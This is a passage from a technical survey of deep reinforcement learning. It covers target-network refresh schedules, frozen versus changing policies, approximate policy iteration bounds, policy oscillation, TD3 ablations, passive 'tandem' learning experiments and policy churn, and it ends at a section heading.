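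Fu and colleagues observed this limit in an experiment where each round of fitted iteration collected 32 new samples and they varied the number of gradient steps per round. Learning was slow with too few steps. Too many steps sometimes gave fast early progress, but then the network overfitted, which lowered returns. Intermediate values worked best.

An n-step target multiplies the frozen value by γⁿ, so for a fixed policy with on-policy data, a complete fit shrinks the error by a factor of γⁿ instead of γ. At γ = 0.99 and n = 20, the factor is 0.82 per refresh, roughly what 20 one-step refreshes achieve, so a longer refresh interval K slows learning less. However, the observed rewards come from the behaviour policy, so off-policy data can bias the target.

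Frequent refreshes can be unsafe even with long targets. *MINT* (2026) trains agents on Atari games from a small amount of experience, using λ-returns, which are weighted averages of targets of many lengths. With one version of these targets, frequent refreshes coincided with large value estimates and poor learning on Breakout, Qbert and Seaquest. Refreshing every 100 gradient steps did not fix every setting, and changing the period did not consistently improve the same agent without λ-returns. *MINT* suggests a feedback loop through the λ-return as a possible cause, but notes that its diagnostics can't distinguish this from overfitting. It proposes varying the period while holding the return, the clipping and the number of updates fixed, and comparing errors on the training data with errors on held-out episodes.

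### Rules that adapt the refresh

A growing schedule fixes K in advance, but Weissmann and colleagues also outline a rule that decides during training when to refresh. The recursion depends on the backup error η(n) and not directly on K, so the agent could refresh as soon as the fit is accurate enough. For each state-action pair in the table, the agent keeps the average TD error since the last refresh. In cycle n, it refreshes when the mean absolute value of these averages over all pairs falls below 1/n². These thresholds have a finite sum, as convergence requires of the backup errors.

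On the 4 × 4 grid, they combined this rule with a minimum period of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 steps and a maximum of one million. The rule ended unnecessarily long cycles early and converged better than a fixed period of one million steps. That fixed period is a weak baseline, though, since K = 100,000 had already worked well at γ = 0.9.

The average TD error is also an imperfect measure of accuracy. An unvisited pair has an average of zero, which looks like a perfect fit. With uniform sampling of 52 pairs, about seven remain unvisited after 100 steps, so the minimum period must be long enough to prevent this. With a constant step size, an entry's average TD error equals its net movement divided by the step size and the number of visits, so it shrinks as visits accumulate, even if noise keeps the entry fluctuating by the same amount. The rule therefore needs step sizes that decay within the cycle.

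The ordinary soft refresh gives the current online parameters the weight τ even when a noisy update has just thrown them off. The t-soft update, an adaptive version from *t-Soft Update of Target Network for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), gives outlying parameters less weight. It treats the moving average as an estimate of the centre of a distribution and replaces the normal distribution behind the ordinary rule with Student's t, which is less sensitive to outliers. *Consolidated Adaptive T-soft Update for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that if the rule suppresses updates too strongly, the target network may never catch up with the online network, and the labels stay out of date.

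Instead of changing the refresh schedule, Pleiss and colleagues select which transitions to learn from. Their method draws twice as many transitions as it needs and computes two TD errors for each, one with the frozen network's target and one with the online network's. It scores how well the two errors agree and keeps the half with the highest scores. If the online error is 2, a frozen error of 1 gets the top score of 1, because the frozen target implies a smaller step in the same direction. A frozen error of 3 scores 0.67, and one of −1 scores 0.4. With this filter, the tenfold increase in K reduced the MinAtar score only from 0.420 to 0.411. On ten Atari games, the filter raised the median peak score by 38%.

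To motivate the filter, they measured how the online network moves between refreshes. In 97.8% of snapshots it was closer to the next target network than the current target network was, and its distance was about a third smaller on average. But the next target network is the online network at the end of the cycle, so parameters that wandered at random in a high-dimensional space would also be closer to it at almost every snapshot, and by a third on average. The measurement confirms that frozen labels go out of date, but it doesn't show that learning moves steadily in one direction.

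The filter also introduces a bias, which Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge. Whether a transition passes depends on its sampled reward and next state, so in a random environment the average label among the selected transitions no longer equals the Bellman backup. The large gains on Atari and MinAtar suggest that this bias matters less there than stale labels do, though it could matter more in environments with more randomness.

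Stopping each fit at the right moment may help less than these gains suggest. Fu and colleagues ran every regression to convergence, then used exact knowledge of the environment to pick the best intermediate network, judged by either its true Bellman error or the returns of its greedy policy. Even this ideal choice improved performance only modestly on their small problems. However, the experiment tested protection against overfitting and still counted the discarded gradient steps as part of training, so it does not show how much computing time an accuracy-based refresh could save in a deep agent.

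## What does holding the policy fixed add?

DQN freezes the values and the evaluated policy together, because its target network both selects the next action and estimates its value. An agent can also freeze only one of them, or neither, which makes four possible targets.

### Four targets

Suppose the next state s' offers two actions. The frozen network gives them values of 1.0 and 0.8, and the online network's values have since moved to 1.1 and 1.5. The reward is 0 and γ is 0.9. In the table, argmax Q_θ is the action with the highest Q_θ value at s'. The last column assumes that the function can represent every value exactly.

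| Frozen part | Target | Label in the example | What learning solves while the frozen part stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (Q-learning) | r + γQ_θ(s', argmax Q_θ) | 1.35 | The Bellman equation for Q* |
| Values and policy (DQN) | r + γQ_θ⁻(s', argmax Q_θ⁻) | 0.90 | A regression whose solution is one Bellman backup of the frozen values |
| Policy only (fixed-policy evaluation) | r + γQ_θ(s', argmax Q_θ⁻) | 0.99 | The Bellman equation for the policy that is greedy under the frozen values |
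| Values only (Double DQN) | r + γQ_θ⁻(s', argmax Q_θ) | 0.72 | An equation that mixes frozen values with current choices and may have no solution |

If learning with any of these targets converges over many refreshes, θ and θ⁻ are equal in the limit, and all four labels are the same. On the same data, the four methods therefore have the same possible limits, which are the solutions of the projected Bellman optimality equation. They differ in how they approach these solutions and in whether they reach one.

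If only the policy is frozen, learning between refreshes is ordinary TD learning for one policy. Freezing the policy does not replace freezing the values, because the labels still change with θ and the method can diverge, as TD learning does on Baird's problem, where the policy never changes.

The 2015 paper on double Q-learning introduced Double DQN to reduce overestimation. If two actions are equally good and their estimates have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the larger estimate is too high by 0.56 on average. Choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with another removes this bias if the two networks' errors are independent. In Double DQN the errors are only partly independent because θ⁻ is an earlier copy of θ, and just after a refresh the Double DQN label equals the DQN label. For given frozen values, the Double DQN label is never higher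 than the DQN label, because DQN takes the largest frozen value.

When the online network chooses the next action and the frozen network evaluates it, the labels may never settle within a cycle. Suppose the discount is 0.9, one action stays in the same state with reward 0, and another ends the episode with reward 0.5. The frozen network wrongly gives them the values 0 and 1. The label for staying is then 0 when the online network rates staying higher and 0.9 when it rates ending higher, so the value of staying falls in the first case and rises in the second. With small steps, it hovers around 0.5, the value of ending, and the higher-rated action keeps switching. The next refresh copies values near 0.5 for both actions, so the label for staying is about 0.45 whichever action is rated higher, and the value of staying settles near 0.45, which is correct.

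### How much of a change in the target comes from the policy?

The four labels also show how to split a change in the target. Between the frozen and the current parameters, the Q-learning target rises by 0.45, from 0.90 to 1.35. We can get from one number to the other by updating the values first or the policy first:

| Order | Intermediate label | Part due to the policy | Part due to the values |
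|---|---|---|---|
| Values first, then policy | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Policy first, then values | 0.72 | −0.18 | 0.63 |

The first order evaluates the switch of action using the new values, under which the second action is better by 0.4, while the second order uses the old values, under which the second action is worse by 0.2. The two results differ by 0.54, which is γ times 0.6, because the second action's value rose by 0.6 more than the first's.

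For a greedy policy, the order also determines the sign of the policy part. Switching to the new greedy action can't lower the target when the switch is evaluated with the new values, because that action is the best one under them. If the old values are used instead, the switch can't raise the target, because the old action was already the best one. Saying that policy changes raised the targets is therefore meaningless without specifying which values were used to evaluate the change. Averaging the two orders gives 0.09 for the policy and 0.36 for the values, but using the average is also a convention.

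An experiment can measure one part directly by holding the other factor fixed. Comparing DQN with Double DQN labels measures the policy part at the frozen values, and comparing fixed-policy evaluation with Q-learning labels measures it at the current values. Neither comparison measures value-estimation error. The value part of 0.09 might be a move towards or away from the old policy's true value, and determining which requires an independent estimate of that true value.

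### Fixing the equation and fixing the data

The evaluated policy and the behaviour policy can each be held fixed. When the evaluated policy is fixed, the learner has a single equation to solve. Fixing the behaviour policy keeps the distribution of new data steady, but a replay buffer delays the effect. A buffer of a million transitions still holds some data from older policies until the agent has taken a million more steps.

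If the evaluated policy is fixed while the behaviour policy changes, the true values stay the same, and so does the solution for a tabular learner. A learner with fewer parameters than states has to trade off accuracy between states, and that trade-off shifts with the data. If the behaviour policy is fixed while the evaluated policy changes, as in Q-learning on a fixed batch, the weighting of states stays the same but the targets are computed under a changing policy. Learning can still diverge in this case, as Q-learning does on Baird's problem.

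Fixing both policies guarantees that linear TD learning converges only when the two are identical. Otherwise the deadly triad remains.

### From evaluation to policy iteration

An agent that learns by evaluating a fixed policy eventually has to change that policy. Policy iteration does this by alternating between fully evaluating the current policy and greedily improving it. With exact values, each new policy is at least as good as the last in every state. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so policy iteration reaches an optimal one after finitely many rounds.

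Approximate policy iteration does the same with learned values. *Approximate Policy Iteration* (Bertsekas, 2010) describes a family of methods that apply the fixed-policy Bellman operator m times before each policy improvement. With m = 1 this is value iteration, which DQN approximates with one backup per target-network refresh. As m grows, the method approaches policy iteration. In practice, a moderate m is the most efficient.

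Holding the policy for longer can prevent divergence that occurs with a target network alone. The x and y problem from the section on changing policies diverges when the agent switches greedily at every refresh, although each policy alone shrinks the error. If the agent keeps each policy for 50 refreshes with complete fits, the length of the error vector (x, y) falls by more than half in each phase, whichever policy the agent holds, so learning converges. But no phase length helps on the one-weight problem at ρ = 1.8, where evaluating even a single policy diverges.

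Least-squares policy iteration (Lagoudakis and Parr, 2003) evaluates each policy in a single calculation. It builds the matrix A and the vector b of the fixed-policy equation Aθ = b from a batch of transitions, solves for θ, and takes the greedy policy. It repeats this on the same batch, using the new policy's next actions, until θ barely changes. It needs no step size or refresh period, and evaluation can't diverge because the method solves the equation directly.

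The solution can still be badly wrong. Suppose every reward in the one-weight problem at ρ = 1.8 is 1, so both states have a true value of 10 at γ = 0.9. Solving w = 1 + 1.8w gives w = −1.25. The learner then assigns the states values of −1.25 and −2.5, even though every reward is positive.

Evaluating a policy with its full observed returns avoids this feedback. *Reinforcement Learning with Unbiased Policy Evaluation and Linear Function Approximation* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2022) proves error bounds for a method that fits a linear value function to such returns. It notes that cutting the returns short and bootstrapping from the current estimate may leave the errors unbounded.

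### How evaluation errors limit the final policy

Suppose every estimated action value, for every policy that approximate policy iteration produces, is within δ of the true one. (Here δ is an evaluation error and not the TD error.) The policies then end up, in the limit, within

2γδ/(1 − γ)²

of optimal. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, traces this classical bound to a 1996 book written with Tsitsiklis.

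If one action's estimate is δ too high and a better action's is δ too low, the greedy choice can pick the worse action and lose up to 2δ. At the next state, that loss is discounted to 2γδ. The mistake can recur at every later step, and the discounted losses add up, so one improvement can make the policy worse by up to 2γδ/(1 − γ).

Now let D be the largest gap between the current policy's action values and Q*. An exact backup would reduce the gap to γD. The wrong choices add 2γδ, and the possible fall in the policy's own value adds γ times 2γδ/(1 − γ), so

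next D ≤ γD + 2γδ/(1 − γ).

Repeating this gives the bound. If the policies converge to a single policy, its value does not fall, and the bound improves to 2γδ/(1 − γ).

At γ = 0.99 the general bound is 19,800δ. With rewards between −1 and 1, the values of two policies can differ by at most 200, so the bound is informative only if every estimate is accurate to about 0.01. If the policies converge, the bound drops to 198δ, which is informative for any δ up to about 1. According to Bertsekas, experiments suggest that the bounds are often conservative and that a few iterations bring most of the eventual improvement.

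Looking several steps ahead when improving the policy also tightens the theoretical bound. *On The Convergence Of Policy Iteration-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Winnicki and Srikant, 2023) replaces the factor 1/(1 − γ)² with roughly 1/((1 − γ^(H−1))(1 − γ)) for an H-step lookahead. At γ = 0.99 and H = 10, this lowers the factor from 10,000 to about 1,160.

The bound doesn't guarantee that the policies converge or that each one improves on the last. It also requires small errors at every state and action, including those the current policy never visits. An agent that trains on its own experience controls only the average error over the states it visits.

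### Perfect evaluation, endless oscillation

Young and Sutton (2020), in *Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification*, built three small examples in which the error on the visited states is zero and the policy still goes wrong. From a start state, the agent goes left through L1 and L2 or right through R1 and R2, and then the episode ends. Without discounting, the left path always earns 0 in total and the right path earns 2. The value function gives L1 and R2 the same value x, and R1 and L2 the same value y. The agent goes right when y is larger than x. The examples differ only in when the rewards arrive.

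| Example | True values of L1, L2 | True values of R1, R2 | After evaluating "left" | After evaluating "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oscillation | 0, 1 | 2, 3 | x = 0, y = 1: go right | x = 3, y = 2: go left |
| Two stable policies | 0, −1 | 2, −1 | x = 0, y = −1: go left | x = −1, y = 2: go right |
| Worst policy | 0, −1 | 2, 3 | x = 0, y = −1: go left | x = 3, y = 2: go left |

In the first example, the policy switches forever. In the second, the outcome depends on the starting policy, and in the third, the agent always ends up on the worse path. Each evaluation fits the two visited states perfectly, so holding the policy fixed for longer would change nothing. The errors are all in the shared values of the unvisited states. In the first example, R2 gets the value 0 after the agent evaluates "left", although its true value is 3.

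A target network wouldn't help either, because the method in these examples doesn't bootstrap. Young and Sutton also analysed a version that does, fitting each new function to a Bellman backup of the old one, as in fitted iteration. They proved that the two methods have the same fixed points when linear functions can represent every deterministic policy's values exactly on the states it visits, with a unique set of weights. Bootstrapping therefore neither creates nor removes the bad policies here.

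Fixed data do stop the oscillation. If a fraction p of the episodes always goes right, the least-squares fit in the first example is x = 3p and y = 1 + p, which doesn't depend on the greedy policy. The agent then settles on the right path when p is below one half and on the left path when p is above one half, so collecting more data on the better path makes the agent choose the worse one. Adding random exploration to the greedy policy doesn't stop the oscillation. If the agent picks its first action at random 10% of the time, p is 0.05 or 0.95, and the policy still switches every round.

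This explains an apparent conflict with Bertsekas, who reports that policy iteration converges when clusters of states share a value. That guarantee applies when evaluation uses fixed weights for the states in each cluster. In Young and Sutton's examples, the weights come from on-policy data, so they change with the policy.

### Chattering

Bertsekas explains such cycles by dividing the parameter space into regions, one for each greedy policy. A complete evaluation of a policy π produces parameters θ_π. If θ_π lies in the region of π, the agent keeps π; otherwise, it switches to the policy whose region contains θ_π and starts evaluating that one. Because there are finitely many policies, the sequence of policies must eventually settle or repeat a cycle.

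If an agent updates its policy continually, its parameters move towards θ_π only until they cross a boundary where the policy changes, and then they move towards the θ_π of the new policy. In the first example, the parameters move towards x = 3, y = 2 while the agent goes right, and towards x = 0, y = 1 while it goes left. With shrinking step sizes they converge to the boundary point x = y = 1.5, but the policy keeps switching between one with a return of 2 and one with a return of 0. This is called chattering, in which the parameters converge but the policy doesn't. A flat curve of value estimates therefore doesn't show that the policy has settled.

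Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* proves that the weights of linear Sarsa converge to a bounded region with probability one when step sizes decay and the agent always explores a little and changes its policy only between episodes. Under a fixed policy, the weights would converge to a point. Each policy change can move that point, but there are finitely many policies, so all the points lie in a bounded region.

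In Gordon's setting, each on-policy update shrinks the distance to its destination in the same ordinary Euclidean measure, whichever policy is active. The x and y problem lacks this protection because each of its two policies shrinks the error only in its own measure. Gordon's bound is very loose, and he warns that it gives little reason to expect useful values.

### Smaller policy changes

A tiny change in the action values can completely reverse a greedy policy, which then changes the data the agent collects. Perkins and Precup, in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, combine complete evaluation with a smoother improvement step. In each round, the agent follows a fixed policy and runs Sarsa with linear features until the weights converge. It then computes a new policy, which must give every action at least a minimum probability and be Lipschitz continuous in the action values,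 so it changes by at most a constant c times the change in the values.

They proved that, for any minimum probability above zero, the policies converge to the same limit from any starting policy if c is small enough. The learned weights change by at most a constant times the change in the policy, so when c times the constants of the evaluation step is below 1, each complete round is a contraction that brings any two policies closer together.

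In the oscillation example, suppose the agent goes right with probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(y − x))), a softmax with sharpness β. Evaluating this policy gives y − x = 1 − 2p. With β = 1, starting from p = 1, successive rounds give p = 0.27, 0.61, 0.44 and 0.53, and p converges to one half. With β = 5, p keeps jumping between about 0.007 and 0.993. It converges for any β below 2, but the resulting policy goes right only half the time and earns 1 on average, while always going right would earn 2.

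The theorem has the same two limits. It doesn't give a value for c, which depends on transition probabilities and rewards that the agent usually doesn't know, and it doesn't guarantee the quality of the final policy. Perkins and Precup suggest starting with a large c and reducing it whenever a round fails to contract. *A reinterpretation of the policy oscillation phenomenon in approximate policy iteration* connects the two kinds of rule by treating many greedy value methods as a limiting case of policy-gradient methods, which adjust a smooth policy step by step.

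Conservative policy iteration, which Kakade and Langford introduced in 2002, directly limits how much the policy changes. The new policy follows the greedy one with probability κ and the old one otherwise. The agent's estimates of which actions are better come from states the old policy visits, but the new policy visits different ones. The gain from mixing in the greedy policy is proportional to κ, while the harm from visiting different states grows only with κ². A small enough κ therefore guarantees an improvement when the values are exact.

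Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues (2025), in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case*, derive a bound of this kind that is largest at

κ = (1 − γ)G/(γNS),

where G is the greedy policy's average advantage over the current policy, N is the average difference between their action probabilities and S is the spread of the advantages. With G = 0.1, N = 1 and S = 1, κ is 1.1% at γ = 0.9 and 0.1% at γ = 0.99. The guarantee is therefore slow to use.

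The guarantee also fails when function approximation makes the values wrong. In the oscillation example, conservative updates raise p when it is below one half and lower it when it is above, so the policy ends up near the same 50/50 policy. In the worst-policy example, the updates move the policy steadily towards the left path.

The 2025 work changes the evaluation step to deal with this. Its method, Reliable Policy Iteration, searches the function class for the f farthest from the previous estimate, rather than the one closest to Q^π, subject to two conditions at every state and action: f must not be lower than the previous estimate, and it must not exceed its own Bellman backup under the current policy. The first condition ensures that the estimates never fall. The second makes f a lower bound on Q^π, because repeated backups can only raise f and they converge to Q^π. A new policy can still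 be worse than the last one, but its true value can never fall below the current estimate.

A conservative version combines this evaluation with the mixing step above. For any closed function class, Eshwar and colleagues prove a lower bound on each new policy's return relative to the current estimate.

The lower bound can be too weak to guide the policy. In the oscillation example with γ = 0.9, the backups at L1 and R1 require x ≤ −1 + 0.9y and y ≤ −1 + 0.9x, which force both values to −10 or below, although the true values lie between −0.1 and 3. With x = y = −10, the bound is valid but gives both paths the same value, so the agent has no reason to go right. Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge that the method can stagnate when the function class contains no improvement that meets the conditions, and regard this as a consequence of its reliability. Checking the conditions everywhere also requires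 a model of the environment. Without one, the method has to use a penalty that enforces them only approximately.

### More accurate values can give a worse policy

The case for holding the policy fixed rests on the assumption that more accurate values lead to a better policy. Bertsekas calls this assumption reasonable but not self-evident, and warns that it may be false in a given problem. A greedy policy depends only on the order of the estimates. If two actions are worth 10 and 9, estimates of 8 and 5 give the right choice despite errors of 2 and 4, while estimates of 9.4 and 9.5 give the wrong one with errors of only 0.6 and 0.5.

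The bound on approximate policy iteration is compatible with this because it limits only the worst case for a given δ, so a smaller δ doesn't guarantee a better policy. Bertsekas also suggests that oscillation between poor policies may explain why approximate policy iteration did badly on Tetris.

Eshwar and colleagues observed the mismatch in an inventory problem with 50 stock levels, 50 order sizes and a linear function with 75 random features. They averaged each method's results over 100 random seeds. Conservative policy iteration and a related method often produced estimates very close to the true returns. Reliable Policy Iteration's estimates stayed below the true returns, but it reached better policies on average and learned faster.

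This comparison doesn't isolate evaluation accuracy, because the accurate methods also changed their policies in small steps, while Reliable Policy Iteration switched to the greedy policy each time. Slow policy updates could explain part of the gap, and also the accurate estimates, since a policy that barely changes is easier to track. The conservative version of Reliable Policy Iteration is a partial control because it keeps the lower-bound evaluation but mixes policies. It remained competitive on the inventory problem, though its results varied more between runs.

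## What happens in experiments when the policy is frozen and learning goes on?

Freezing the policy while continuing to train the values can separate the effects of a changing policy from those of value learning. If learning still diverges, a changing policy cannot be the cause. The results depend on whether the evaluated policy or the behaviour policy is frozen, and on whether researchers measure the value estimates or the returns of a policy that acts on them.

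### Target networks with and without a fixed policy

The most direct test of a target network under a fixed policy is in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018). The agents, like DDPG, have separate value and policy networks. The task was Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that learns to hop. The experiment compared soft update rates of τ = 1, 0.1 and 0.01, which give the target networks time constants of about 1, 10 and 100 gradient steps. At τ = 1 there is effectively no target network. The policy stayed fixed in one set of runs and kept learning from the current value estimates in the other.

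With a fixed policy, the value estimates converged similarly at all three target-network refresh rates. Removing the target network only made them more volatile. When the policy kept learning, fast refreshes made the estimates diverge.

The divergence on Hopper therefore required policy updates. Divergence does not always require them, since TD learning diverges on Baird's problem with a fixed policy. Fujimoto and colleagues do not specify which policy they froze or whether it also collected the data. If it did, the data were on-policy, which is the easiest case for TD learning.

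The rate τ also sets the update speed of the delayed copy of the policy network, which picks the next action in each label. If the policy is learning, a larger τ brings both new values and new actions into the labels sooner, so the diverging runs don't show which of the two causes the divergence. Another of their results suggests that the policy's delay matters little. They trained an agent whose labels take the next action from the current policy and that action's value from the slow copy of the value network, as Double DQN does. It overestimated values about as much as DDPG, because the policy changes so slowly that its current and delayed versions are nearly the same.

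Policy learning is dangerous because it favours actions whose values are too high. Fujimoto and colleagues show that a learned value equals the expected return minus the discounted sum of future TD errors:

Q_θ(s_t, a_t) = E[ Σ γ^(i−t) (r_i − δ_i) ], summed over all steps i from t onwards.

Suppose γ = 0.99 and TD errors of size 0.05 remain after training. If the errors are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, they mostly cancel, and their discounted sum has a standard deviation of about 0.35. If they are all −0.05, the value estimate is too high by 5. A policy that maximises the estimates tends to select for errors of one sign, unlike a fixed policy.

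The proof of this bias compares two small policy updates from the same starting point, the first following the learned values and the second following the true values. Each resulting policy scores at least as well as the other under the values it followed. So if the learned values do not underestimate the second policy on average, they overestimate the first.

They also measured this overestimation directly in DDPG on Hopper and on Walker2d, a two-legged walker. They averaged the value estimates over 10,000 states and compared them with the discounted returns of 1,000 episodes in which the agent followed its current policy. The estimates were clearly too high.

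### The policy delay also slows the target network

Fujimoto and colleagues concluded that the value network's error should fall before the policy changes. Their agent, TD3 (twin delayed DDPG), therefore takes one policy step for every d = 2 value steps. It also trains two value networks and uses the lower of their estimates in the labels, and it adds noise to the next action so that the values vary smoothly between similar actions.

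The experiments tested each component by removing it from the full agent and by adding it alone to a retuned DDPG. The table gives rounded average returns over ten runs of a million steps each.

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 9,533 | 3,305 | 4,565 | 4,185 |
| TD3 without the delay | 9,591 | 2,407 | 4,696 | 3,754 |
| Retuned DDPG | 8,401 | 1,062 | 2,362 | 564 |
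| Retuned DDPG with the delay | 7,589 | 1,465 | 2,460 | 896 |

Removing the delay from TD3 lowered the return by 27% on Hopper and 10% on Ant, and raised it slightly on the other two tasks. Adding the delay to DDPG raised the return on Hopper and Ant, changed it little on Walker2d and lowered it by about 10% on HalfCheetah. The Ant result is uncertain because the delay changed TD3's score by only 431, while the standard deviation of its best average return was about 1,000 across runs. The Hopper result is stronger because the corresponding standard deviation was about 115.

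Even on Hopper, the ablation does not isolate the effect of holding the policy fixed, because TD3 refreshes its target networks only when it updates the policy. With τ = 0.005 and d = 2, the target moves at an effective rate of about 0.0025 per value step, which gives a time constant of about 400 steps. Removing the delay doubles that rate and shortens the time constant to about 200 steps. A cleaner control would update the policy at every step and set τ to 0.0025. This would still double the number of policy steps, so it would also need a run with a smaller policy learning rate.

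### Two agents, one stream of data

The Hopper experiment measures value estimates. In *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021) tested whether an agent can still act well when it cannot influence its data. They trained Double DQN agents in pairs. The active agent plays an Atari game and learns as usual. The passive agent has the same architecture but different initial weights, and it trains on the same batches in the same order. It plays only when the researchers test it.

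The passive agent generally did much worse than the active agent, a result called the tandem effect. The effect appeared across 57 Atari games, in smaller tasks, and with a different agent. After 100 million steps, the two agents preferred different actions in more than 75% of the states in the data, on average. In about 12 of the 57 games, the passive agent increasingly overestimated some values.

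Ostrovski and colleagues computed the passive agent's labels using the active agent's choice of next action, its value estimate for the next action, or both. Using both gave the two agents identical labels, which were good enough for the active agent to learn the game. Even so, the gap in returns shrank only a little, and the passive agent failed to learn effectively except in the easiest games, such as Pong.

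Taking the values from the active agent almost completely removed the overestimation. Bootstrapping therefore amplified the passive agent's value errors, but it did not cause most of that agent's poor performance.

The passive agent lacks information about actions the active agent rarely takes. If the active agent picks a random action 1% of the time, more than 99% of the transitions contain its preferred action. A passive network can fit all of these and still rate some other action too high. An active agent that makes this mistake tries the action and learns that it is worse, but the passive agent never gets that correction.

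Several variations support this explanation:

- When the active agent explored more, the passive agent did better relative to it.
- When the passive agent learned the active agent's values for every action, instead of only the recorded ones, the gap shrank greatly and closed in some games.
- More gradient steps per batch made the passive agent worse, so it was not simply undertrained.
- A passive agent that drew 10% to 20% of its training data from its own play did much better, and an even mixture closed the gap.

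*The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* (2024) repeats the test with a more controlled design. The two agents train on the same batches, and the passive agent generates a set percentage of the training episodes. The passive agent still did significantly worse, even though the agents differed systematically only in how much of the data each had generated. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) reports a similar decline in agents that learn a model of their environment. The passive agents did even worse when trained on expert data, but mixing in data from weaker policies helped.

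### Freezing the policy that collects the data

In the experiments above, the data kept changing as the active agent learned. A second design, the forked tandem, makes the data stationary. The researchers train an agent normally for part of its training, copy it, and freeze the original as the behaviour policy. They then continue to train the copy on data the original generates. The copy starts with the weights of a good policy, and its first data come from that policy.

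| What happens after the fork | How the copy learns | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The frozen policy keeps generating new data | Double Q-learning | Returns fall quickly in all but the easiest games |
| The replay buffer stops changing | Double Q-learning | Returns fall more slowly |
| The original agent trains for a million steps, returns to its weights at the fork and repeats | Double Q-learning | Better than with a frozen policy, similar to a frozen buffer |
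| The frozen policy keeps generating new data | Sarsa, whose label uses the action the policy actually took next | Evaluation succeeds on the data, but returns collapse |
| The frozen policy keeps generating new data | Regression on full observed returns | Evaluation succeeds on the data, but returns collapse |

The first three designs hold only the data-generating process fixed, or nearly so. The copy still runs Q-learning, so its evaluated policy changes with its values. Ostrovski and colleagues ran the last two designs to test whether Q-learning itself was the cause. These designs fix both the evaluated policy and the behaviour policy, and the regression on full returns also removes bootstrapping.

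Holding both policies fixed made evaluation work. The error on the frozen policy's own data fell, and the value estimates similarly converged for a fixed policy on Hopper. But the returns collapsed when the copy acted greedily on these values, with occasional random actions. When the copy started from fresh weights, the error still fell, but the returns never rose above those of a random agent.

Stationary data are therefore not enough for stable control with a neural network. This failure differs from the deadly triad because it occurs without bootstrapping. As in Young and Sutton's examples, the errors lie outside what the policy's own data cover. Here the errors are in the values of actions the policy rarely tries, and choosing actions greedily from these values leads to bad behaviour.

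Ostrovski and colleagues conjecture that deep reinforcement learning for control is unstable on almost any fixed data distribution unless it is strongly regularised. They also caution against explaining DQN's success as approximate policy iteration, because improving on an approximately evaluated policy seems fragile.

The conjecture is broader than the experimental evidence. The experiments mostly used Double DQN on Atari games, and enlarging the passive agent's replay buffer slowed its decline. Ostrovski and colleagues also note that earlier work obtained strong offline results from the full 200 million transitions of a training run. The caution about policy iteration applies most clearly to long phases in which both the policy and its data stay fixed, because an agent that soon acts on its new policy can correct its mistakes.

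*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes an experiment that freezes only the evaluated policy. Its agent, SV-PPO, is a modified version of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which improves a policy network in small steps. SV-PPO updates its behaviour policy every round, but updates its evaluated policy only after a convergence measure has stayed below a threshold for four iterations in a row. In a navigation task with several rooms, it updated the evaluated policy 40 times in 195 rounds.

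SV-PPO overestimated values less than PPO along one wall and converged to the optimal policy, while PPO's policy stayed weak in one of the rooms. The data came from a policy that kept changing, which fits Ostrovski and colleagues' suggestion that the data should overlap with what the next policy will do. However, this was a single illustrative task, and SV-PPO changes both the data and the length of each evaluation phase.

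### How quickly a greedy policy changes by itself

A greedy policy can change even when its performance does not. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured how often one gradient step changes the highest-valued action. They compared the online network with a target network one step older, on replay-buffer states from 15 Atari games. On average, this action changed in about 9% of states per step for Double DQN and about 6% for R2D2, a large recurrent agent. Each step trains on a small batch, so most of the changes occur in states outside it.

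Policy churn is the rapid change in an agent's preferred actions during learning. In a DQN run of 10 million gradient steps, the preferred action in an average state changes about a million times. On Pong, it still changed in about 5% of states per step after the agent had reached its best performance. More than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, estimated how many steps it takes to change the preferred action in 10% of states. Their median estimate was 1,000 steps, but the measured figure is about one.

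These agents had target networks, which Double DQN refreshed every 7,500 gradient steps and R2D2 every 400, so a target network evidently does not prevent churn in the online network. Between refreshes, it does keep churn from affecting DQN's labels, but not Double DQN's, because there the online network picks the next action.

To find the cause of churn, Schaul and colleagues used the forked tandem and changed one thing at a time. Churn stayed about the same both when they froze the policy that generated the data and when they replaced the bootstrapped labels with observed returns. Neither changes in the data nor moving targets are therefore the main cause, so freezing the targets cannot remove the churn.

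Schaul and colleagues found a large drop in churn only when they froze every layer except the last, which leaves a linear function on fixed features. They attribute churn to noisy updates of a deep network, in which each update can change the values in every state. Similarly, the tandem effect nearly disappeared when the passive agent trained only the last layer.

The churn rate does not measure how much the labels change. If the preferred action switches between two nearly tied actions and the new one is ahead by 0.01, the switch adds only 0.01γ to a Q-learning label computed with the new values. Measurements on R2D2 also suggest that much of the churn is back and forth. The share of states with a different preferred action rose to between 20% and 60% and then levelled off, so the policy differed from the original little more after 100 steps than after 20.

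Churn also helps the agent explore. When Double DQN agents acted with the target network, their policy changed only every 7,500 gradient steps, and their scores fell in some games. When they also stopped taking random actions, performance collapsed in most games. Agents that acted with the online network usually did well without random actions.

Acting with the target network changes only the behaviour policy, and the labels are computed as before. Schaul and colleagues also tested a third network used only for acting, varying how often it was refreshed while keeping the target network's schedule the same. Refreshing it about every 1,000 gradient steps kept most of the exploration benefit. Most of the churn is therefore unnecessary for exploration, but a behaviour policy that stays fixed for too long loses some of the benefit.

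This may also explain why returns fell faster with a frozen policy than with a frozen replay buffer. Double DQN takes one gradient step for every four actions, so a buffer of a million transitions contains data from about 250,000 slightly different greedy policies.

### When value changes and policy changes feed each other

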